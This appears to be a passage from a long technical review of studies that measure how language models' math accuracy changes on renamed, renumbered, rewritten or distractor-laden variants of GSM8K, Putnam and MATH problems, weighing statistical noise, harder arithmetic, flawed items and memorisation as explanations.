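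The added clauses are meant to make a problem harder. In one original problem, the solver must find the cost of a 60-minute call whose price per minute falls after 10 minutes. The first added clause is another price cut after 25 minutes, and the second is a discount on bills above $10. These versions need more reasoning, so a lower score on them is not a variant drop. GPT-4o-mini scored 19 points lower on variants with two added clauses than on ordinary variants, while o1-preview's score did not fall.

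Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy the most. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, and one small open-weight model lost more than 65 percentage points. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another problem is to find what a shopper should pay now for school supplies, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

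### The conclusion about pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, which distinguishes it from repeating or imitating solutions seen before. They hypothesise that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. They conclude that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning", but accept that this matching can go beyond memorised text to fairly abstract solution steps.

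They draw on the differences in score between the 50 variant sets, the lower average on variants, and the effect of the irrelevant clauses. They also mention contamination as a possible reason for the lower average. These observations should be considered separately, because chance can explain the differences between sets and bigger numbers may explain much of the lower average, but neither explains the effect of the irrelevant clauses.

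### The spread between variant sets

GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from about 91% to 98% across the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues found any such variation striking, since changing the names would not affect how well a student who understood the problems could solve them.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in a 2025 article for ICLR Blogposts that chance alone would produce a spread at least this wide. GPT-4o averaged 94.9% on sets of 100 problems. At that average, the standard error formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the observed value was 1.9. For the other three closed models, the formula predicts 2.3 to 2.8 points, and the observed values were 1.6 to 2.0.

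The real spread is smaller because all 50 sets use the same templates. A hard template is hard in every set, so differences in difficulty between templates do not make the sets differ. The size of the shortfall implies a correlation between variants of the same template of roughly 0.3 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for the other three, lower than the 0.74 that Qiu measured on a small open-weight model.

The same formula explains why Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores vary more on harder problems. As accuracy falls towards 50%, p(1 − p) grows, so the spread has to widen. For GPT-4o-mini with two added clauses, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the measured one was 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead took the wider spread as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult.

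In the later conference version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that the disagreement is about what reasoning is. They reject the idea that a true reasoner's answers should vary like coin tosses. In their view, a true reasoner would solve either every renamed version of a problem or none, depending on whether it understood the problem, so its total score would hardly vary. When they tested the open-weight model Gemma2-9B with only the names changed, its answers did not follow this pattern.

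This shows that the model is inconsistent, which Ivanova and colleagues had not denied. If the model had memorised the published problems, we would expect it to do worse on new versions of them, and this result doesn't show that it does. A model that makes a mistake on one problem in twenty, whether published or new, also fails the strict standard.

### Whether accuracy fell by more than chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues originally tested the drop in scores as if the score on the original questions were exact. Across the 50 variant sets, o1-preview averaged 92.7% with a standard deviation of 1.82 points, so the average has a standard error of 1.82/√50, or 0.26 points. By that test, the original score of 96% is almost 13 standard errors away. But the 96% comes from a single try at 100 questions and has its own standard error of about 2 points. With that error included, the 3.3-point drop is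 at most 1.7 standard errors, which is within the range expected from chance. A question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but the team did not publish the models' results for each template.

Ivanova and colleagues therefore compared the two scores with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The scores differed significantly for only four of the 25 models, none of them closed. Three of the four did worse on the variants, and one, Llama3-8B, did better.

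Two of those four results may be clerical errors. In five cases, including Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, Mirzadeh's table gives identical variant scores for the base version of a model and the version trained to follow instructions. When Długosz and colleagues later ran these models, the base version of Gemma-7B dropped 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8B lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

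A test of one model on 100 problems can easily miss a small drop, so Ivanova and colleagues also analysed the models together. Related models tend to make similar mistakes, so they picked one from each of seven families. The decline was barely significant with the largest model of each family (p = 0.047) and not significant with the smallest (p = 0.078). Ivanova and colleagues call this weak evidence that models do worse on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, and let the reader choose between the two approaches.

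### Bigger numbers in the variants

A real decline could still come from harder arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template Mirzadeh's paper uses as its illustration can never produce the original problem. In that problem, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and, as the answer, 14 bouncy balls. The template draws a total between 100 and 500 and an answer between 85 and 200. Either the printed example differs from the working template, or the software that checked the original values ignored the ranges.

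To see how much this could matter, they measured how often two small models correctly add numbers of various lengths, then estimated how often each model would get all three sums in the toy problem right, assuming it had understood the problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original numbers. The 4.5-point gap is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. One template cannot represent all 100, but the Phi-3.5-mini estimate shows that a model could lose several points through arithmetic errors alone.

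Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they had to widen the ranges slightly to get 50 variants from each template, and that models handle numbers of this size well. When they checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's answers, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference compounds when a solution contains several equations. If a problem needs four and any mistake spoils the answer, the chance of making no mistakes falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for 2 of the 8 points that this model lost.

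Długosz and colleagues examined the whole set in May 2026 and have since revised their analysis. At the size cutoff where the originals and variants differ most, the share of whole numbers below the cutoff is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

They also reran 20 of the open-weight models and analysed the results with a mixed model, a statistical method that separates the effect of interest from differences between problems. For each language model they fitted the equation

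log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + difficulty of the template + effect of being a variant

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. Using their logarithm keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. The middle term gives each template its own difficulty, to account for how its variants cluster. To find the margin of error, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model.

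Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20, but the drop was significant for only eight. After a correction for making 20 comparisons, it remained significant only for Phi-2, which fell from 60% to 40%. The decline was probably more widespread than these counts suggest. Each model tried each original problem only once, so even a fairly large drop could miss the threshold, as the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B's 7.1-point loss did (p = 0.078). Nineteen falls out of 20 would also be unlikely if the variants were no harder for the models, even allowing for how closely some of the models are related. A modest general decline is more likely, which leaves its cause in dispute.

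To test whether larger numbers were responsible, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. The problem about Maya's pencils, which uses 4, 12 and 15, has a sum of 2.9. With 47 boxes of 68 pencils, the sum would be 4.7. When they included this sum in the equation, the variant effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

They then asked the eight models to write short computer programs, which a computer ran to get the answers. The size of the numbers no longer mattered, and Phi-2's drop of 20 points became a gain of 4 with the simpler of two program formats. Phi-2 had evidently set up most of the problems correctly and then miscalculated. Number size did not explain the drop for two other models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, and Długosz and colleagues suspect that these had learned patterns from training data. But rewording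 the eight worked examples made the drop insignificant for these models too, so sensitivity to the prompt is another possible explanation.

Długosz and colleagues left out the four closed models because of cost and practicality, and every model they tested has fewer than 30 billion parameters (weights). Their findings therefore show possible problems with the benchmark but don't establish what caused the drops for o1-preview and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's drop of 0.1 points is too small to need much explanation.

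### A second look at the irrelevant details

None of these objections applies to the irrelevant-clause result. Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop was significant for all 25 models, and GPT-4o's 32-point drop is far too large to result from chance or from slightly bigger numbers in the problems.

Ivanova and colleagues did question whether the result supports the pattern-matching account. Mirzadeh and colleagues had shown models eight solved versions of the same problem before the one with the irrelevant clause, so a model only had to copy the method. Some models improved a great deal, but others did not, and Ivanova and colleagues point out that a good pattern matcher should have found this easy.

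Another explanation is that the details are not clearly irrelevant. School problems seldom include a fact for no reason, so a solver may assume the detail matters. In March 2026, independent researchers tested this idea on the dated version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024 and on two newer closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had never released its irrelevant-clause problems, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write a new distracting detail for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, and 945 of the results were usable. On this unfiltered set, the drop was almost the same as in the original study.

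They then had another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, judge whether each detail could reasonably affect the answer. It classed only 117 of the 945 as irrelevant. One of these was a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. One it did not class as irrelevant was a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 problems with irrelevant details, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

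A set of 117 problems is too small to reliably detect a moderate drop. If a model newly fails 3 of them because of the added detail and newly solves 1, its drop is 1.7 points, with a 95% interval that reaches up to about 5. Even if the model newly solves none, the drop is statistically significant only with at least 6 new failures (5.1 points). The true drop has to be about 7 points for an 80% chance of seeing that many. For added details of this kind, the rerun therefore rules out a drop anywhere near the 32 points of 2024, but it would probably have missed a real drop of 3 or 4 points.

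The researchers also had Claude Opus audit the details, and it agreed poorly with GPT-5.5. Opus accepted 36% of the details and GPT-5.5 only 12%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.32. Much of the disagreement arose because GPT-5.5 was stricter. If the kappa refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting a detail, two auditors with these acceptance rates could not score above about 0.40, and a score of 0.32 means that Opus also accepted roughly 100 of the 117 details GPT-5.5 accepted. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on Opus's larger selection. That selection, with about 340 problems, gives a more sensitive test, although many of the problems share a template.

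A more serious weakness is that language models did the judging. A model misled by a detail may label it ambiguous, and the filter would then remove details that mislead models but would not mislead a careful person. Only human solvers could rule this out. The published examples suggest that some added details are ambiguous and others are clear but still mislead models. A problem in Mirzadeh's paper asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could fairly wonder whether the donated items count. The shopper's question about what to pay now is clear, and o1-preview still got it wrong. Without Apple's original problems, nobody can say how many were of each type.

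### Results on newer closed models

At least one newer closed model also shows a small drop on ordinary variants. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of problems, each a GSM-Symbolic variant and its original. With written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. The model failed 18 variants whose originals it had solved and solved 5 whose originals it had failed. The drop was 1.7 points when the model wrote a program to solve each problem, and 1.4 points when it wrote and ran the program step by step. The differences between the three methods were not significant (p = 0.096).

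A split of 18 to 5 would be significant if the 1,000 variants were independent, with an exact p-value of about 0.01, but they come from only 100 templates. If changes within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the drop of 1.3 points widens from (0.4, 2.2) to (−0.5, 3.1), which includes zero. The benchmark was also public before the model's training data ended, so the drop might have been larger on new templates.

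Some failures reflect flaws in the questions more than in the model. In one problem, Pat is filling a flower bed 111 feet long with flowers that grow 12 inches wide and needs "to leave 1.5 feet between every plant". Pat has 17 flowers and must buy the rest at $6 each. All three methods failed every version, usually with an answer near $162, which Kutakh at first attributes to a basic misunderstanding by the model. The answer key gives $342, which allows 1.5 feet in total for each plant, so 74 plants fit and Pat buys 57. An answer of $162 allows each plant a foot of width plus a gap of 1.5 feet, so 44 fit and Pat buys 27. The second reading is closer to the text. Kutakh also suggests testing such problems on people to find out whether the dataset is at fault.

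This item lowers scores on both originals and variants, so it doesn't affect the drop, but another unclear item does. Allan has 40 cannolis, buys 60 more, and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean 40 fewer than 60 or 40 fewer than 100. All three methods nearly always gave the expected answer to the original version. In the variants, both program-writing methods failed 9 of 11 times, and written reasoning failed twice. The single-program method newly failed only 31 problems in all, so this template could account for more than a quarter of them.

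Scores dropped much more on a different set of templates. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) made templates from 248 grade-school problems in nine languages and tested each model on five versions of every problem. They turned off the models' separate reasoning mode, or set it to the minimum where they could not turn it off, but still asked for step-by-step solutions. The English results, in percent, were as follows.

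| Model | Originals | New numbers | New names, irrelevant sentence | New numbers, irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 91.7 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 83.1 | 94.6 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 94.4 | 96.2 | 93.2 |

Adding an irrelevant sentence lowers these models' scores by 1 to 5 points, whether the names or the numbers are also changed. That is much closer to the filtered result of the March 2026 rerun than to the large drop in 2024. Xu's team wrote sentences that relate to the story and use its characters, but these may not be as misleading as the detail about five undersized kiwis.

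The effect of new numbers is harder to interpret. Even on a cautious estimate that treats the five versions of a problem as one, GPT-4.1's loss of 15 points is more than five standard errors, while GPT-5's loss of 4 is only about two. GPT-4.1's loss is surprising because GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, lost almost nothing on Apple's templates. Larger numbers could explain the drop, especially for models with little room to reason. Faulty questions could also contribute. The two strongest closed models and three dissimilar open-weight models all scored between 92.7% and 94.4% on the new numbers. Scores tend to bunch like this when a few percent of the questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, though a few very hard questions would have the same effect.

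Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such faults before measuring the drop. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, they rebuilt Apple's 100 templates and translated them into 14 other languages. They generated 20 versions of each problem, gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, and reviewed by hand every template on which it made a mistake. One question asked "how much more likely" one roll of a die was than another, when their chances were one half and one quarter. The answer could be a ratio or a difference of 25 percentage points, so they added the unit to the question. Automatic tests confirmed that every template could reproduce its original problem, which Ivanova and colleagues had found that Apple's example could not do.

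On the corrected templates, the average drop in English was 1.7 points (95% interval from a gain of 0.6 to a drop of 4.0). Across all 15 languages it was 3.1 points, and in Russian it was 5.5. Enevoldsen and colleagues scored only open-weight models, many of them newer than those in the 2024 study, so the English figure does not directly correct the earlier one. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to find errors but published no accuracy for it. None of these studies gives a template score for a closed model released since mid-2026.

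## Competition problems with renamed symbols and changed numbers

Grade-school problems are now too easy to tell strong models apart, so other researchers have changed competition problems in the same ways. Two of the main studies use problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual North American contest for undergraduates. These problems usually need a proof or several linked ideas, and even the best model in these studies failed more than a fifth of them. Both teams found that closed models did worse on the changed versions, and one presented this as a sign of memorisation.

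### The 19.6-point drop in Putnam-AXIOM

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda et al., 2025) contains 522 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2023. A program marks each response by comparing its final answer with the correct one, so every problem needs a single final answer. The team added a small last step to 221 problems to meet this requirement. For example, a question about which whole numbers have a certain property became a question about the sum of the first k such numbers.

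The team wrote scripts that generate variants of 100 of the problems. All 100 scripts rename the variables, and 37 also change the constants. The team also reworded the problems. In one original problem, the solver must count the points on a grid with coordinates from 0 to 2011 that can never be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. A variant extends the grid to 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. The answer for a grid that runs to n is 5n − 2, so the larger number adds almost no work.

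*Putnam-AXIOM* reports in its abstract that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points less on the paired variants. But 41.9% is its score on all 522 problems, and only 100 have variants. In the results table, o1-preview scored 51% on the originals of those 100 and 43% on the variants, a drop of 8 points. A drop of 19.6 points from 41.9% would make the variant score about 22%, which the table lists for GPT-4o instead. The 8-point drop is the better measure because it compares the same problems.

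The abstract also reports that the other 18 models all declined, ten of them with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. But the table lists 20 other models, of which 17 did worse on the variants, two scored the same and one gained a point. GPT-4o fell from 30% to 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 28% to 27%.

The confidence intervals come from five runs on the same 100 problems, with new variants each time. Like those of Terminal-Bench, they exclude data noise. By Wang's rule of thumb, a single paired comparison at this accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, and averaging five runs could reduce it to about 2.2 at best. The 8-point drop for o1-preview is therefore 1.6 to 3.6 standard errors, which could be weak or strong evidence.

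Gulati and colleagues also simulated contamination by training an open-weight model further. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants, so the drop from originals to variants grew from 11 points to 47. Heavy memorisation can therefore produce a far larger drop than any closed model showed.

### How PutnamGAP changes a problem

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) introduces PutnamGAP, a larger set of 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 with five variants of each. Four of the variants only rename symbols. In a problem about the shape of a buoy, the radius r becomes "radius" (a descriptive name), "monument" (an unrelated word), "perimeterlength" (a misleading term) or "qzxwvtnp" (random letters).

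The fifth variant is a rewrite that changes the problem and its answer but should keep the plan of the solution. The original buoy is a cylinder with two cones, each as tall as the cylinder, and the solver must find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. The rewritten buoy has one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and its flat bottom counts towards the surface area. In both problems, the solver writes down the area and volume, eliminates one variable, differentiates and checks the endpoints. Hao and colleagues call these rewrites parametric variants in the conference abstract, but the rewrites change much more than the numbers.

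OpenAI's o3, which is also one of the tested models, helped to make all the variants. For the renamings, it suggested new names, and a program checked that they were not already in use and substituted them. The rewrites took five steps:

1. o3 divided the official solution into linked steps.
2. It described the method of each step in general terms.
3. It replaced one of the mathematical objects at the start of the solution.
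4. It carried the change through all the later steps.
5. It wrote a question to fit the new solution.

For example, a solution that starts from a + b ≥ 2√(ab) could start from a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac) instead. The method is the same, with b + c in place of b.

Five separate runs of o3 then judged each rewrite. Hao and colleagues accepted a rewrite once all five runs approved it in two consecutive rounds, and had o3 repair it if any run rejected it. Of the 1,051 rewrites, 987 passed without repair and the other 64 passed after repair.

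### Drops in points and in proportion

Hao and colleagues tested 18 models once on every version. The table shows the accuracy of four closed models, in percent.

| Model | Originals | Descriptive names | Unrelated words | Misleading names | Random letters | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
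| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

According to the conference abstract of *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, o3 lost 4.7 points on renamed problems and 12.9 on parametric variants. The 4.7-point loss is for random letters, which lowered o3's score the most of the four renamings. Descriptive names raised its score by 1.3 points, and its average loss across all four renamings was 2.3 points.

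The four models lost similar amounts on the rewrites, between 12.7 and 14.9 percentage points. Their proportional losses differed more: Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19% of its original score and Claude Opus 4 lost 48%. A small drop in points can make a weak model look robust. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.6 points, but that was 60% of its original score of 4.3%.

The size of a proportional decline also depends on which score a study divides by. Gulati and colleagues report a 36% decline for GPT-4o, dividing its 8-point loss by its variant score of 22%. Dividing by the original score of 30%, as is usual, gives 27%.

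An earlier version of the PutnamGAP paper combined the results into a robustness index. A model lost credit for each problem that it solved in its original form but failed as a variant. The index averaged the credit over all the problems, with 1 meaning no loss. GPT-4o-mini fails more than 95% of the originals and cannot lose credit on those problems, so its index is close to 1 however badly it does on the variants. Hao and colleagues have since dropped the index and advise reporting renamings and rewrites separately.

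They now use a loss rate, the share of a model's solved originals that it then fails as variants. Across all models, the loss rate was 57% for rewrites and 30% for descriptive names. Yet average accuracy with descriptive names fell by only 0.8 points, so the models must have newly solved almost as many problems as they newly failed, as one would expect from prediction noise. Hao and colleagues gave four models a second try, with no extra help, at renamed problems the models had newly failed, and the models solved about a quarter of them. A loss rate therefore means little without knowing how often the same model fails a solved original on a second try.

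Some of the renamed problems have the same wording as the originals. The buoy question, for example, contains no symbols, so all four renamed versions match the original word for word, and only the reference solution is different. Any difference in score on this problem must come from chance or from the marking.

### Ninety comparisons

The study tests 18 models on five variants, which gives 90 comparisons with the originals. Stars in the results table mark p-values below 0.1, and chance alone would produce about nine of those in 90 tests. Hao and colleagues also ran McNemar's test on the matched pairs, but the stars match an unpaired calculation, which is less sensitive.

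The losses on rewrites are too large for this to matter. o3's loss on them is about six standard errors even without pairing. But its 4.7-point loss with random letters has an unpaired p-value of about 0.03, well above the 0.0006 threshold under a Bonferroni correction for 90 tests. Accuracy still fell in 67 of the 72 renaming comparisons, so a small general decline is likely. This count overstates the evidence somewhat, because each model tried the originals only once, and a lucky run on them would make all five kinds of variant look harder.

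Some of the decline may have little to do with mathematics. Of the problems that Claude Opus 4 solved originally but failed with misleading names, 63% had answers that were under 200 characters or less than a quarter as long as the original answer. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model gave up, but a refusal or an interrupted response would look the same. In a trial of o3 on 100 problems with random letters, accuracy was 48% with the usual prompt and 58% with a short added instruction to restore standard variable names, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If that gain is real, o3 could do the mathematics in some of these problems but failed them because it did not rename the variables first.

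### Mistakes in model-written problems

Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed rewrite has less than a one in ten billion chance of acceptance. They assume that a judge wrongly approves a flawed rewrite 4% of the time, that acceptance takes ten approvals, and that there are 14 pairs of consecutive rounds in which this could happen:

14 × 0.04¹⁰ < 10⁻¹⁰

This holds only if the judges make mistakes independently, but all of them are o3, reading the same text. If o3 tends to miss a particular flaw, ten approvals may be little more reliable than one. The 4% figure is also doubtful because it comes from one mistaken decision among 25 rejected variants, so it measures wrong rejections rather than wrong approvals.

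People also checked 10% of the accepted rewrites and found no substantive errors. A clean check of about 105 rewrites would normally mean that at most about 3% are flawed, too few to explain a 13-point drop. However, all four rewrites that the paper prints as examples of a model losing track of the solution plan are flawed. In each case, o3 had solved the original problem but failed the rewrite.

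The clearest case involves three power series, u, v and w. The original problem is to prove that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. In the rewrite as printed, the constant term of u is 2 instead of 1, and the task is to prove that the same expression always equals 8. It does at x = 0, but at x = 1 it is about 8.008, so the claim is false. Either the paper misprints the rewrite or all the judges approved a false statement.

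In another example, the original problem is to find the length of a curve between two points. In the rewrite, this becomes the length of "the segment whose end-points are the two points" on a curve. o3 calculated the straight-line distance, which is what "segment" usually means, and Hao and colleagues counted this as a planning failure. In a third example, the original offers a choice between a proof about determinants and a problem about quadratics. o3 chose the quadratics, but the rewrite contains only the determinants, so o3 had no earlier plan to reuse.

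The remaining example extends a problem about a line to many dimensions and replaces the line with a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. In three dimensions, many planes meet the stated condition, and none has the single length the question asks for.

The four examples were selected and all come from the 1930s, so they cannot show how many of the 1,051 rewrites are flawed. Independent mathematicians would need to check a random sample to estimate that. The examples do, however, make it hard to rely on the manual check that found no flaws.

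Testing o3 on problems it rewrote could also favour it, since it may process problems it wrote more easily. There is no clear sign of this, because o3's score fell about as much on the rewrites as the scores of other strong models.

### Proofs graded by a model

Of the 1,051 problems, 803 require a proof, which a program cannot grade by comparing final answers. GPT-4o graded the solutions, given each problem and a reference solution. It was instructed to fail any proof with an unjustified step or a calculation error. For the other 248 problems, it graded mainly on the final answer. GPT-4o itself solved only 6.5% of the original problems, though checking a proof against a reference is easier than finding one.

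Scores depend heavily on the grading standard. Gulati and colleagues found that o1-preview often reached the correct final answer without justifying it. In one case, it showed only that a number could not exceed 2n, then gave the correct answer, n, without ruling out the values in between. *Putnam-AXIOM* gives full credit for this, while a grader following PutnamGAP's strict instructions should give none, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

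Hao and colleagues had three models from different companies grade the same 50 solutions, and each pair gave the same grade on 49 or 50 of them. People also checked 10% of the grades. More than 97% of the solutions that the grader marked correct were correct, and it accepted more than 97% of the correct solutions.

Errors at this rate would not create a drop if they were equally common on originals and variants. Suppose the grader passes a share f of wrong solutions and fails a share g of right ones. A model whose true accuracy is p then scores

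p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g)

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the first f and multiplies the true drop by 1 − f − g. With f and g both at 3%, a true drop of 12.9 points would appear as 12.1. The grader could create a false drop only by grading variants more harshly. This could happen because the reference solutions for the originals come from published books, while those for the rewrites come from o3, and the grader may fail a correct answer if o3's solution is wrong.

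### Whether the rewrites are harder

A rewritten problem can also be valid but harder than the original. The best ratio of height to radius for the original buoy is exactly 2√5/5. The same method works for the rewritten buoy, but the algebra is harder because the solver has to find the root of a cubic equation, about 1.552.

To find out how common this is, Hao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare the difficulty of the two problems in each of the 1,051 pairs. They gave it both problems and their solutions in random order, without indicating which was the original or how any model had scored. It rated 487 rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally difficult.

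On the 537 equally difficult pairs, average accuracy fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a drop of 3.4 points (95% interval 2.1 to 4.8), compared with about 10 points on the full set. These pairs make up half of the total but account for less than a fifth of the overall loss. Their originals were harder than average, so accuracy had less room to fall, but the proportional loss was also smaller, at 16% compared with 35% on the full set. In another check, limited to the 333 pairs in which the rewrite and its solution were similar in length to the original, accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

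Added difficulty probably explains much of the drop on the rewrites. The 3.4 points that remain are not much more than the 2.0 points that models lost on the same problems under the worst renaming. However, this comparison relies on a language model's judgment of difficulty rather than a measurement, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that the remaining pairs are equally hard.

### Memorisation or failure to adapt

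The two Putnam teams disagree about whether models had seen the original problems. Gulati and colleagues consider it likely, since the problems are freely available online. Hao and colleagues took most of their problems from scanned books and argue that accurate digital copies were not in the usual web collections. If Hao and colleagues are right, recall of the originals cannot explain most of the drop in scores.

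Hao and colleagues' results allow a partial test for contamination. The rewrites lowered models' scores by 12.1 points on the 518 problems that *Putnam-AXIOM* also covers and by 7.7 points on the other 533. The larger drop on the shared problems could reflect contamination, because those problems had already circulated in a public dataset. But *Putnam-AXIOM* selected problems with answers that a program can check, and models probably solve more of these in their original form, so their scores have more room to fall.

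Hao and colleagues propose instead that models fail to carry a solution plan into a new setting. They gave four models the opening of an expert solution to problems the models had newly failed. This helped significantly with renamed problems but not with rewrites (p = 0.078), which they take as a sign that the two kinds of failure differ. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ratio of new successes to new failures was similar for renamed problems (90 to 28, or 3.2 to 1) and rewrites (15 to 6, or 2.5 to 1), and the test on rewrites had far fewer cases.

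*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates recall from failure to adapt more clearly. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each problem, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still solves the first variant, but the second needs a different and harder method. Both variants have new answers, and a second person checked each variant. The table gives accuracy in percent.

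| Model | Originals | Same method | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The three reasoning models lost almost nothing when the old method still worked, so they had not simply memorized the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5 to 6 points, roughly two standard errors. The abstract reports losses of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but these are differences between the two kinds of variant. Measured from the original problems, the losses are 15.8 and 14.3 points. The new problems are harder by design, so these losses are not variant drops in the usual sense.

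MATH has a training set, which developers may use, and a separate test set. The open-weight model MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the originals from the training set but only 7% of their same-method variants. On test-set problems, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the variants. Its accuracy therefore dropped only on problems it had probably seen, as expected if it was recalling solutions. None of the nine closed models shows such a contrast. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking comes closest, with a loss of 5 points (a net eight problems) on the training set and a gain of 3 points (a net four problems) on the test set. Because these changes are small and this is the largest contrast among the nine models, it may be due to chance.

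The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the harder variant, the three are chosen in order and the second must sit next to both of the others, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this as the original condition and answered 1/12. In 20 more attempts, it was right half the time, and about three of the ten errors were the same mistake.

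Another variant requires only the smallest number that satisfies an equation, while the original requires all of them. In 5 of 20 tries, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both, which was the right answer to the original.

Huang and colleagues call this memorisation of methods. They inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to it. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Literal repetition was rarer. For most models, fewer than 10% of the errors on the harder variants matched the original problem's answer, and almost none of the solutions were copied.

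Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which corrected 24% to 40% of the large closed models' errors on the harder variants. It also caused new errors, equal to 18% to 40% of the original number, so most models gained less than 5 points overall. Some of these changes are prediction noise, but the result suggests that a model can misapply the method from a similar-looking problem in the prompt, not only from one it memorised in training.

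### Later models

All the closed models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. For the revised version of their paper, Hao and colleagues tested two newer DeepSeek models on a sample of 100 problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had valid responses and grades for both versions of 76 problems. Its accuracy on these fell from 56.6% on the originals to 32.9% on the rewrites. It failed the rewrites of 24 problems it had originally solved, and solved the rewrites of 6 it had originally failed (p = 0.0014). DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost between 20 and 26 percentage points in each of three runs, so an unlucky run does not explain its drop.

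These losses are larger than those of the 2025 models, which suggests that newer models still do worse on the rewrites. But the sample may have the same faults as the full set, and Hao and colleagues did not report a separate result for the pairs rated equally difficult. None of the three studies tests a closed model released in 2026.

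## The same problem in a different wording or layout

Changing a problem's numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and rewriting a competition problem can make it harder or even false. Testers can avoid both risks by changing only the text, not the mathematics. Golsefid distinguishes rewordings, which keep the meaning and every quantity, from layout changes, which keep the exact words but alter how they appear. If accuracy falls after either kind of change, harder mathematics can't be the reason, but the new wording may be faulty, and text that is hard to read adds work.

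### Rewording school problems
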